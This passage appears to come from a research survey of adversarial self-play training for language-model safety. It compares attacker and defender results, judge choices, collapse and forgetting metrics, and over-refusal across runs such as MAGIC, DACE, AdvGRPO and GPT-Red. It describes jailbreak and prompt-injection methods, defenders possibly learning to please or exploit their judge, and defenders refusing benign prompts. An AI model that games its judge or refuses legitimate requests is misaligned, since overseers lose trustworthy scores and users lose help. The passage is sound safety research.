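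The last two columns show another problem, a loss of quality that a count of refusals would miss. After self-play, the model complied with slightly more XSTest prompts than before, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. The version without private reasoning kept its win rate, so the drop may be due more to the reasoning format than to the game. Adding supervised training on good answers brought the win rate back to 38.1%.

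Attack success is just as ambiguous on the attacker's side. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept succeeding, but when GPT-4o classified its attacks into 35 tactics, 86.3% used the same one. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacker's prompts. Liu and colleagues also report that the base model's perplexity was 24.7 on the self-play attacks and 8.6 on the other attacker's. The classification by tactic is better evidence of variety, because perplexity measures how unexpected a text is and would also be high for gibberish.

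### AdvGame's judge

When Paulus and colleagues had their judge score each reply separately, the benchmark results got worse, but rewards on held-out prompts looked better for both attacker and defender. The rewards of the two versions weren't directly comparable, because each version was validated with the same judge that trained it, which put the rewards on different scales. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't reveal whether models have learned to exploit a judge if that judge also scores the test. Both players' rewards improving together is another reason for suspicion. This is impossible in a zero-sum game. In AdvGame it can happen legitimately, for instance when both players learn to avoid gibberish, but it would also happen if both learned to please the judge.

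Reward curves can still be useful when the judge stays the same. When Paulus and colleagues generated replies from the latest weights instead of averaged ones, the curves were lower and the benchmark results were worse.

### Measuring collapse and forgetting

*DACE* (November 2026) turns two of the failures in the table into numbers. It divides attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of risk and 10 attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the distribution of attacks over the cells and $H(\mathbf{p})$ its entropy, the attacker has collapsed when

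$$\frac{H(\mathbf{p})}{\log 120}$$

falls below a chosen threshold. The ratio is 1 when attacks are spread evenly over all the cells and 0 when they all fall in one. An attacker that divides its attacks equally among six cells scores 0.37.

For forgetting, the paper takes the attacks that succeeded at some step $t_0$ and averages the change in their success rates by a later step $t$:

$$F(t_0,t) = \text{average of } \big[\text{success rate at } t - \text{success rate at } t_0\big]$$

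The defender counts as having forgotten if $F$ exceeds a positive tolerance, but this definition misses an important case. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time, the defender learns to cut this to 5%, and the rate later returns to 80%. The defender has forgotten everything it learned about the attack, but $F$ is zero. Comparing the final success rate with the lowest rate since $t_0$ would catch this.

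The experiments use a simpler measure that avoids the problem. They replay 4,000 attacks from an earlier point in the run against the final defender and report how many succeed. The system has a separate remedy for each failure. The attacker earns extra reward for using neglected cells, and the defender practises on a stored pool of earlier attacks. Removing each remedy in turn from the training of Qwen2.5 7B gave these results:

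| Version | Entropy ratio at step 300 | Cells used at step 300 | Attacks from step 100 that beat the final defender | Attack success, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.90 | 100% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| No diversity reward | 0.52 | 35% | 9.4% | 15.0% |
| No replay of old attacks | 0.89 | 99% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

The two incomplete versions look alike in the last column, but the other columns show that the attacker in one used a narrow range of attacks, while the defender in the other forgot how to handle earlier attacks. The figures come from one run per version. The cells were also defined by hand, so an attacker could use all 120 and still miss attacks that the grid doesn't cover.

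The paper also checked for cycling, in which some later defenders would lose to earlier attackers, by testing attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other. No defender gave harmful replies to more than 1.9% of the HarmBench requests when facing an attacker from an earlier round. Later attackers did better against a fixed defender, and later defenders did better against a fixed attacker.

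### Changing the judge

Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, both supplied the rewards for *DACE* and scored its main results. The paper also scored the same models with two other judges. The table shows attack success rates (%) on WildJailbreak for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Judge | Original model | *MAGIC* | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, used in training | 70.1 | 19.8 | 6.8 |
| WildGuard | 86.3 | 46.7 | 25.7 |
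| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 26.2 | 25.7 |

The paper correctly concludes that the ranking of the methods stays the same when the judge changes, but the near-zero attack rates don't. The margin can still vary widely. The lead over *MAGIC* is 13 points under the training judge, 21 under WildGuard and half a point under GPT-4o.

The judges' scores differ much more after training than before it. On plain HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o both rated about 25% of the original model's replies harmful. For the trained defender, the rate was 0.9% with Qwen3Guard and 12.2% with GPT-4o. The paper attributes the gap to GPT-4o's finer scale, which picks up differences among nearly safe replies that a yes-or-no classifier misses. This can't be the whole explanation, because WildGuard is also a classifier and it gave the same 25.7% as GPT-4o on WildJailbreak.

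A gap like this could also mean that the defender has learned the training judge's blind spots. Training with a different judge is a better test of that. When a defender was trained with rewards from WildGuard instead, attacks still succeeded only 7.4% of the time, as judged by Qwen3Guard. That defender could not have learned blind spots peculiar to Qwen3Guard, so much of the gap probably comes from Qwen3Guard being lenient toward cautious replies, though the two classifiers may share some blind spots.

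Liu and colleagues ran a similar test in the other direction, training Self-RedTeam with Qwen3Guard and scoring it with WildGuard. WildGuard rated its replies harmful on 44.1% of the disguised prompts, compared with 48.9% for the version trained with WildGuard. Self-RedTeam's gains therefore don't seem to depend on using the same judge for training and testing.

### When the trained attacker is the weaker one

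Low attack success in training can mean that the attacker has failed. *DACE* tested several attackers on 600 plain harmful requests from WildJailbreak, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Attacker | Average over four unfamiliar models | *MAGIC*'s defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| *MAGIC*, step 150 | 43.9 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
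| *MAGIC*, step 300 | 14.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7 | 16.3 | 5.3 |

Between steps 150 and 300, the *MAGIC* attacker's success against *MAGIC*'s own defender halved. The same attacker also became much worse against four models it had not trained against, and ended below the untrained attacker on each of them. The first drop would look like progress by the defender in a training log, but it may partly reflect a weaker attacker. A stronger attacker from outside the run succeeded against *MAGIC*'s defender more than four times as often as *MAGIC*'s own attacker did. The cross-play between Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play and Self-RedTeam used outside attackers in the same way.

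The first row also shows that neither pair was at an equilibrium of the harm part of the game. At equilibrium, no other attacker could do better against the same defender. The untrained attacker succeeded nearly three times as often as the final *MAGIC* attacker against *MAGIC*'s defender, and nearly twice as often as the final DACE attacker against DACE's. The paper takes the DACE attacker's 5.3% as evidence of a strong defender, since that attacker does so well elsewhere. The defender is strong, but the untrained attacker's 10.3% is a better estimate of its weakness. Part of the difference may come from the rewards, because the DACE attacker also earned points for diversity and trained under a different judge.

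### Training a new attacker

The general method is to freeze the defender and train an attacker against it from scratch. With one player fixed, finding a best response is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Timbers and colleagues used this method to estimate exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. The trained attacker may fall short of the true best response, so its score gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

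The bound was fairly tight where it could be checked. In Leduc poker, a small card game, the neural network found 86% of a random player's exploitability and 93% of a trained agent's. In a much larger poker game, it found 99% for the random player but only 69% for a player that always calls. An older search method with a hand-written poker rule found 65% for the random player and 99% for the one that always calls. A safety test should therefore use several kinds of attacker and report the worst result.

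A strong opponent can be a poor tester. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random only breaks even on average against a player who always picks rock, while always picking paper would win every time. Timbers and colleagues saw something similar in Leduc poker, where a near-equilibrium strategy beat the trained agent but won only about 30% of what it could have won.

A failed search also doesn't prove the defender is safe. In chess, the method trained an opponent that could beat an agent from early in training but not later versions. Timbers and colleagues think the opponent never won a game against the later agents, so it had no successes to learn from. An attacker that faces a nearly safe defender has the same problem. Starting the attacker from a capable model, or using a judge that gives partial credit, would give it more to learn from.

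Estimates of the duality gap in generative networks usually start the search for the worst opponent from the current opponent's weights, which saves time. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) points out that gradient methods stop wherever the slope is zero, whether or not that point is an equilibrium. If the current opponent is already at such a point, the search stays there and the estimated gap is close to zero. A collapsed attacker is therefore a poor starting point in safety training. Grnarova and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, which picks the worst opponent from copies saved during training.

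Exploitability can also be a poor measure of quality. Timbers and colleagues note that a chess player who always resigns is exactly as exploitable as a strong player with one fatal weakness, since both can lose every game. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the weakness. Under a safety-only reward, this measure would make an always-refuse defender look like the strongest even though it is the least useful, because no amount of training would find a harmful reply.

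Go programs can have large weaknesses even after a great deal of self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a leading program, at superhuman settings. The adversaries won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, without playing Go well themselves. Human experts could learn the method and use it to beat other superhuman programs, and the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. A developer who had only watched KataGo play ordinary strong opponents would have had no reason to suspect the weakness.

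Some apparent weaknesses come from the scoring rule. The Go program that Timbers and colleagues tested lost because the new opponent steered games toward final positions that it won under computer rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the game to the program. After a successful attack on a language model, a person should likewise read the replies before concluding that the defender rather than the judge is at fault.

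### When benign tests run out of room

Benign test sets are limited in a different way, because most models already score near the top. *DACE* reports XSTest compliance on Qwen2.5 7B for its own method and *MAGIC*, with three training runs of each. The averages were 94.1% and 94.2%, a smaller difference than a single prompt would make, and single runs typically varied by a few tenths of a point. *DACE* rightly concludes that compliance was preserved and that any ranking of the two methods on this test is noise.

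Even a defender that refuses none of 250 randomly chosen benign prompts could have a true refusal rate as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Refusals concentrated on one topic are harder to detect. A defender that refuses every question about locks would be useless to locksmiths, but it would lose only 0.4 percentage points on a 250-prompt test with one such question. The earlier game with 20 benign prompts has about a million equilibrium defenders, and a test that includes only ten of those prompts couldn't distinguish between defenders that differ only on the other ten.

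An adversarial search for refusals avoids some of this because it looks for the topics where the defender fails. The *DACE* attacker already does this during training, where a refusal on a benign seed counts as a successful attack. Running the same search with a fresh attacker after training would estimate exploitability under a reward that penalises over-refusal.

### Internal signs of refusal

When a defender refuses a benign prompt, it may have misclassified the prompt as harmful, or it may refuse prompts whether or not they are harmful. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart using the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token. They look for directions, which are patterns in those numbers that they can measure, strengthen or remove.

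*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one such pattern in several chat models. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results do not show whether the pattern represents harm or only the act of refusing.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations in Llama and Qwen models clustered by whether the prompt was harmful at the last token of the user's instruction. At the end of the full input, after the markers that close the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused fell in the harmless cluster at the first position and the refused cluster at the second. The model seems to have represented these prompts as harmless and refused them anyway.

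*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also tested cause and effect by asking the models whether a harmless prompt could cause harm. Strengthening the harm pattern changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal pattern left it at "No". In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal. The refusal pattern may make words like "No" more likely, which would keep the answer at "No" even if the model's assessment of harm had changed.

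Later work supports the separation but suggests it varies between models. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the harm signal peaked in the middle layers, while the change that produces a refusal grew much larger in later layers and pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3, an open model, and found that refusal depended on a narrow harm signal and made little use of the model's broader moral knowledge. In a less direct comparison, refusal in a Llama model seemed to draw on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen was inconclusive.

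For safety training, the most promising use is to diagnose partial over-refusal. Suppose a defender refuses a question about a locked phone. If its harm signal is low, the developer could raise the reward for answering. If the signal is high, the defender has to get better at telling such prompts from harmful ones. But a strong harm signal on harmful prompts doesn't by itself show that a defender discriminates. An always-refuse defender may keep the harm signal of its reference model without using it, so a developer would also have to check that changing the signal changes the reply.

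The harm signal can also be an artefact. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured it in 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the last token of the instruction explained the readings. A probe for this signal may respond to whether a prompt ends in a question mark or a full stop. The paper stopped using the signal as a comparison for refusal, but correcting for the last token made the readings agree well between identically trained models. A developer who compares harmful and benign prompts should therefore choose pairs that end in the same token.

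## What do published training runs show?

Six training systems described in 2026 all produced defenders that resisted attacks better, but only three of the teams reported how often their models refused benign prompts both before and after training. On the WildJailbreak benchmark, all three found that these refusals increased, usually by 2 to 11 percentage points. No final defender that faced benign prompts refused all of them. The systems differ most in whether training included benign prompts and what reward the defender received for answering them.

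### Training on harmful prompts alone

Wang and colleagues come closest to the safety-only game. Their defender trains only on harmful goals and earns the full reward for a refusal, so always refusing is an equilibrium strategy. They add a store of past failures to this game. If the attacker does badly, the system saves the harmful goal, and if the defender does badly, it saves the attack. It later replays the saved items with the highest priority, which for item $i$ is

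$$(1-\bar r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on the item, $n_i$ the number of times the system has replayed it, $N$ the number of items in that store and $c$ a constant. The first term favours bad failures and the second favours items the model has seldom revisited. With 100 items, the square root falls from 2.1 for a fresh item to 0.65 after ten replays. Once the model handles an item well, the system drops it.

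On Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate of the PAIR attack fell from 80.4% to 2.4%, and that of the GCG attack fell from 85.2% to 1.7%. GCG succeeded 4.7% of the time without the replay and 5.8% of the time without the shared model. The rise from 1.7% to 5.8% without the shared model is in tension with the argument that sharing weights between the roles weakens the defender.

Wang and colleagues measured over-refusal on OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that models tend to reject. Their Qwen defender refused 25.3% of them, while four other defences refused between 29.6% and 36.2%. We can't tell whether training increased refusals, because the comparison leaves out the original model. But the defender was far from refusing everything, although the reward would have allowed that. It also lost some general ability, as its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 79.5 to 72.6.

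An ablation in *MAGIC* shows that a single test of benign prompts can miss severe over-refusal. A Qwen2.5 7B defender trained without an attacker, on only plainly worded harmful prompts, complied with 99.6% of XSTest prompts, but its compliance with disguised benign prompts from WildJailbreak fell from 99.2% to 49.6%. A defender that refuses a quarter of OR-Bench prompts could likewise do much better or worse on other benign prompts.

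*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from harmful requests alone, 200 of them in nine styles of rewriting, but rewards refusals differently. An unsafe reply scores −1, a plain refusal 0, and a safe and helpful reply +1. *TriPlay-RL* also trains the judge, alternating with the attacker and the defender, using labels decided by a majority vote of several expert models. The attacker gets a higher reward for prompts that also work on other families of models and a lower reward for prompts that resemble its earlier successes.

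In a zero-sum game with this defender reward, always refusing would remain an equilibrium strategy if there were even one request that the defender could only refuse.

After ten rounds of training, the success rate of attacks on a Qwen3 14B defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, two collections of harmful requests. Tan and colleagues report that the model kept its reasoning ability, and they suggest that it learned to balance safety with usefulness because it was rewarded for helpful replies. Their planned evaluation of the defender covers attacks, reasoning, coding and instruction following, but not benign prompts that sound dangerous, so a model could refuse harmless questions about locks without lowering its mathematics scores.

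### Adding benign prompts

*MAGIC* trains on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 benign seed prompts, and its attacker rewrites both kinds. The defender's reward has a harm term and a refusal term, much like Self-RedTeam's. Before the game starts, *MAGIC* trains the attacker on examples of 20 ways to rewrite harmful prompts, with the reasoning behind each rewrite, and on 20,000 benign prompts that another model has disguised.

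On Qwen2.5 7B, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 70.1% to 19.8%, while compliance with disguised benign prompts fell from 99.2% to 96.8%. The 14B model had a lower attack success rate after training, 7.6%, but its refusals on XSTest rose from 6.4% to 11.2%. The paper concludes that its safety gains did not come from overly conservative refusals, which is a fair conclusion for the 7B model and Llama but less so for the 14B model.

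Two other ablations change the attacker. In the table, benign compliance and attack success are percentages measured on WildJailbreak. The gap is compliance minus attack success, the same rough measure of discrimination used for Self-RedTeam.

| Qwen2.5 7B defender | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Benign compliance, WildJailbreak | Benign compliance, XSTest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 29 |
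| No attacker, harmful prompts only | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 37 |
| Prepared attacker, then frozen | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 79 |
| Attacker without preparation | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 80 |
| Full system | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 77 |

The last three versions separate harmful from benign prompts about equally well on WildJailbreak. The full system is the least cautious of them and does better than the other two on XSTest. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, a live attacker made the defender more cautious than fixed prompts did. The disguised benign prompts used to prepare the full system's attacker may partly explain the difference, since an attacker that can write such prompts gives the defender more practice in answering them.

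*MAGIC* helped less against attacks spread over several turns. An outside attack method that tries ten strategies per request still succeeded on 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9%.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system that trains the attacker and the defender in alternation, ten steps at a time. On a harmful request, the defender earns one minus the harm score the attacker receives. Benign requests go straight to the defender, and the judge scores its answers for relevance and detail. This resembles the two-prompt game with a separate helpfulness term, in which the attacker can't withhold benign requests. Unlike Self-RedTeam's reward, AdvGRPO's also penalises vague answers. However, the attacker never disguises a benign request, so the defender gets little practice with the kind it is most likely to refuse by mistake.

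With a 7-billion-parameter attacker, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 85.9% to 31.7%, and compliance with disguised benign prompts fell from 99.2% to 95.6%. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the two figures fell to 21.2% and 88.8%. XSTest compliance was 95.6% before and after training with the smaller attacker, and fell to 93.6% with the larger one. The larger attacker therefore produced a safer defender that also refused more benign prompts.

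Bullwinkel and colleagues report higher XSTest compliance for AdvGRPO than for Self-RedTeam (82.8%) or AdvGame (81.2%), but the apparent lead comes from a difference in measurement. They took the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame figures from Paulus and colleagues, who had measured the original Qwen model at only 82.4%. Relative to their own baselines, Self-RedTeam gained 0.4 points, AdvGame lost 1.2, and AdvGRPO lost between 0 and 2.

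Results varied widely when the ablations were repeated with three random seeds. Attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8% (standard deviation 5.4 points) for the full method and 32.1% (standard deviation 16.9 points) when the attacker started without preparatory training. Differences of a few points between single runs of other systems may therefore be due to random variation.

### Mosaic attacks

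In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues trained three models on multi-turn conversations, with a separate adapter for each role. They used 815 malicious and 900 benign seeds and held out 100 more of each for testing.

Their judge labels an attack "defanged" when it fails through the attacker's own mistake. Suppose the attacker splits a harmful request into three questions but leaves out the dangerous part. The defender answers all three and no harm results, but this does not count as a successful defence. The judge also scores each turn for progress toward the harmful goal, so the attacker gets a training signal even when the whole conversation fails.

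The table shows percentages before and after training. The attack figures use the untrained attacker, and the later ones are averages over three checkpoints.

| Model | Test | Attack success | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | Held-out seeds | 17.0 → 7.7 | 0.0 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | AdvBench | 22.4 → 7.1 | 1.9 → 7.6 |
| Qwen3.6 | WildJailbreak | 15.4 → 7.3 | 1.4 → 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 | Held-out seeds | 63.0 → 48.5 | 0.0 → 5.8 |
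| Gemma 4 | AdvBench | 69.9 → 52.5 | 0.0 → 5.5 |
| Gemma 4 | WildJailbreak | 42.1 → 36.2 | 0.1 → 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Held-out seeds | 7.5 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | AdvBench | 6.0 → 2.2 | 21.7 → 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | WildJailbreak | 6.0 → 3.8 | — |

Qwen hardly over-refused on seeds like those it had trained on, but refused over 5 points more on the two unfamiliar tests. A developer who checked only the held-out seeds would have missed nearly all of this. Gemma's refusals on WildJailbreak rose by more than its attack success fell. They also had a standard deviation of 6.6 points between checkpoints, so the choice of checkpoint could matter as much as the training method. La Malfa and colleagues warn against treating lower attack success alone as better discrimination.

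Low attack success on WildJailbreak is also partly due to a limit of the test. When the team had a model split 40,000 of WildJailbreak's harmful objectives into harmless-looking pieces, only 38.8% kept their original intent.

The timing of refusals shows whether the defender was using earlier turns of the conversation. After training, Qwen refused more on WildJailbreak from the first turn onward. It had seen only one message by then, so the extra first-turn refusals must come from greater caution toward single prompts. Gemma's increase came later in the conversation, which fits better with a defender that keeps track of earlier turns.

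### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

GPT-Red is the largest of these runs, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. It mainly concerns prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model disobey higher-priority instructions. In a direct injection, the text comes from the user, and in an indirect one, it is in an email, web page or file that the model reads during a task.

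Wallace and colleagues rewarded the defenders for resisting the attack and for completing the original task. With indirect injections, this strongly discourages over-refusal because every round contains a legitimate task. A defender that stops work whenever it sees suspicious text loses reward, whatever prompt the attacker chooses.

The incentive to avoid refusing is weaker for direct injections and ordinary jailbreaks. For direct injections, a program often checks whether the defender kept to a rule. A refusal satisfies a rule against revealing a PIN but breaks a rule that requires text in a given format. For ordinary jailbreaks, the attacker tries to raise a harm score and the defender tries to lower it, which is close to a safety-only game. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks.

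OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the players. In their July announcement, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct test, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier.

Indirect injections succeeded more often. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August update to the system card gives average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, three versions of GPT-5.6. The model resisted a smaller share of attacks in harder tests by Wallace and colleagues, who trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, as well as on kinds of task kept out of training. In these tests,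 it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

OpenAI acknowledges in the announcement that a model can look safer by refusing more, so it also tested general abilities and over-refusal. Wallace and colleagues report that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected" and infer that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests by default. Neither the announcement nor the paper gives over-refusal scores, so a reader can't tell whether "unaffected" allows for a rise of a few points, as in the smaller runs. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. A similar search for benign requests that GPT-5.6 refuses would test over-refusal better than a fixed list of requests.

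OpenAI used precursors of GPT-Red on every production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. It also planned to use stronger versions on future models. This makes it plausible that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were trained similarly, but doesn't confirm it.

The evidence on other companies' models is older. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of reinforcement learning on attacks from people, prompted models or real traffic. They place 2025 work on Gemini among methods that only prompted an attacker or trained one on narrow goals. Neither reference shows that the current Claude or Gemini models were trained against an attacker trained alongside them.

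### More cautious, but also more discriminating

The next table compares the runs, with percentages before and after training. Attack success is measured on WildJailbreak unless the table lists another test, and a dash marks a missing figure. The gap is again benign compliance minus attack success.

| Run | Defender | Attack success | Benign refused, WildJailbreak | Benign refused, XSTest | Gap |
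|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MAGIC* | Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 → 19.8 | 0.8 → 3.2 | 6.0 → 5.5 | 29 → 77 |
| *MAGIC* | Qwen2.5 14B | 58.3 → 7.6 | 0.0 → 5.6 | 6.4 → 11.2 | 42 → 87 |
| *MAGIC* | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9 → 14.7 | 0.8 → 3.2 | 9.2 → 6.8 | 33 → 82 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 7B attacker | Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9 → 31.7 | 0.8 → 4.4 | 4.4 → 4.4 | 13 → 64 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14B attacker | Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9 → 21.2 | 0.8 → 11.2 | 4.4 → 6.4 | 13 → 68 |
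| La Malfa and colleagues | Qwen3.6 | 15.4 → 7.3 | 1.4 → 6.7 | — | 83 → 86 |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Gemma 4 | 42.1 → 36.2 | 0.1 → 10.6 | — | 58 → 53 |
| La Malfa and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.0 → 3.8 | — | — | — |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen3 14B | 31.5 → 4.6 (JailbreakBench) | — | — | — |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 80.4 → 2.4 (PAIR) | — (25.3 after training on OR-Bench) | — | — |
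| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | — → 0.05 (direct injections) | — | — | — |

Refusals on WildJailbreak rose in all seven rows that give both figures. On XSTest, they rose in two rows, fell in two and stayed the same in one. The extra refusals were therefore mainly on benign prompts that look like attacks, as with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame.

The gap between benign compliance and attack success widened in every row except Gemma's. Most of these defenders got better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones, even though they refused more of both. If a defender had simply been drifting toward always refusing, both rates would have approached zero, and so would the gap.

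Severe over-refusal occurred with LifelongSA and latent adversarial training, and published results probably understate how often it happens. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that they trained until the rewards converged while making sure helpfulness stayed high, and a team whose defender starts refusing everything will usually change the settings and try again. The defenders also started out answering nearly all the benign prompts in the table, so these runs provide little evidence about a model that begins by refusing most of them.

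None of the runs establishes that training reached an equilibrium. *MAGIC* comes closest to claiming it. It tests attackers and defenders from different stages of the run against each other on 320 HarmBench requests and concludes, because the results settle, that the game came to "reach an equilibrium". But those attackers all come from the same run, and in the tests that *DACE* reports, even an untrained attacker did better against the final defender than the final attacker did.

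In AdvGRPO, the rewards levelled off after about 500 steps. By then the attacker had narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests, and "Do Anything Now" prompts from outside the run still succeeded 24% of the time. Two methods for keeping the attacker's word choice varied did little to broaden its strategies. In the smaller experiments behind GPT-Red, attack success kept rising and falling as the attacker found new strategies and the defender learned to resist them. Wallace and colleagues describe this as healthy learning, and it may well be, but it is also a sign that both were still adapting.
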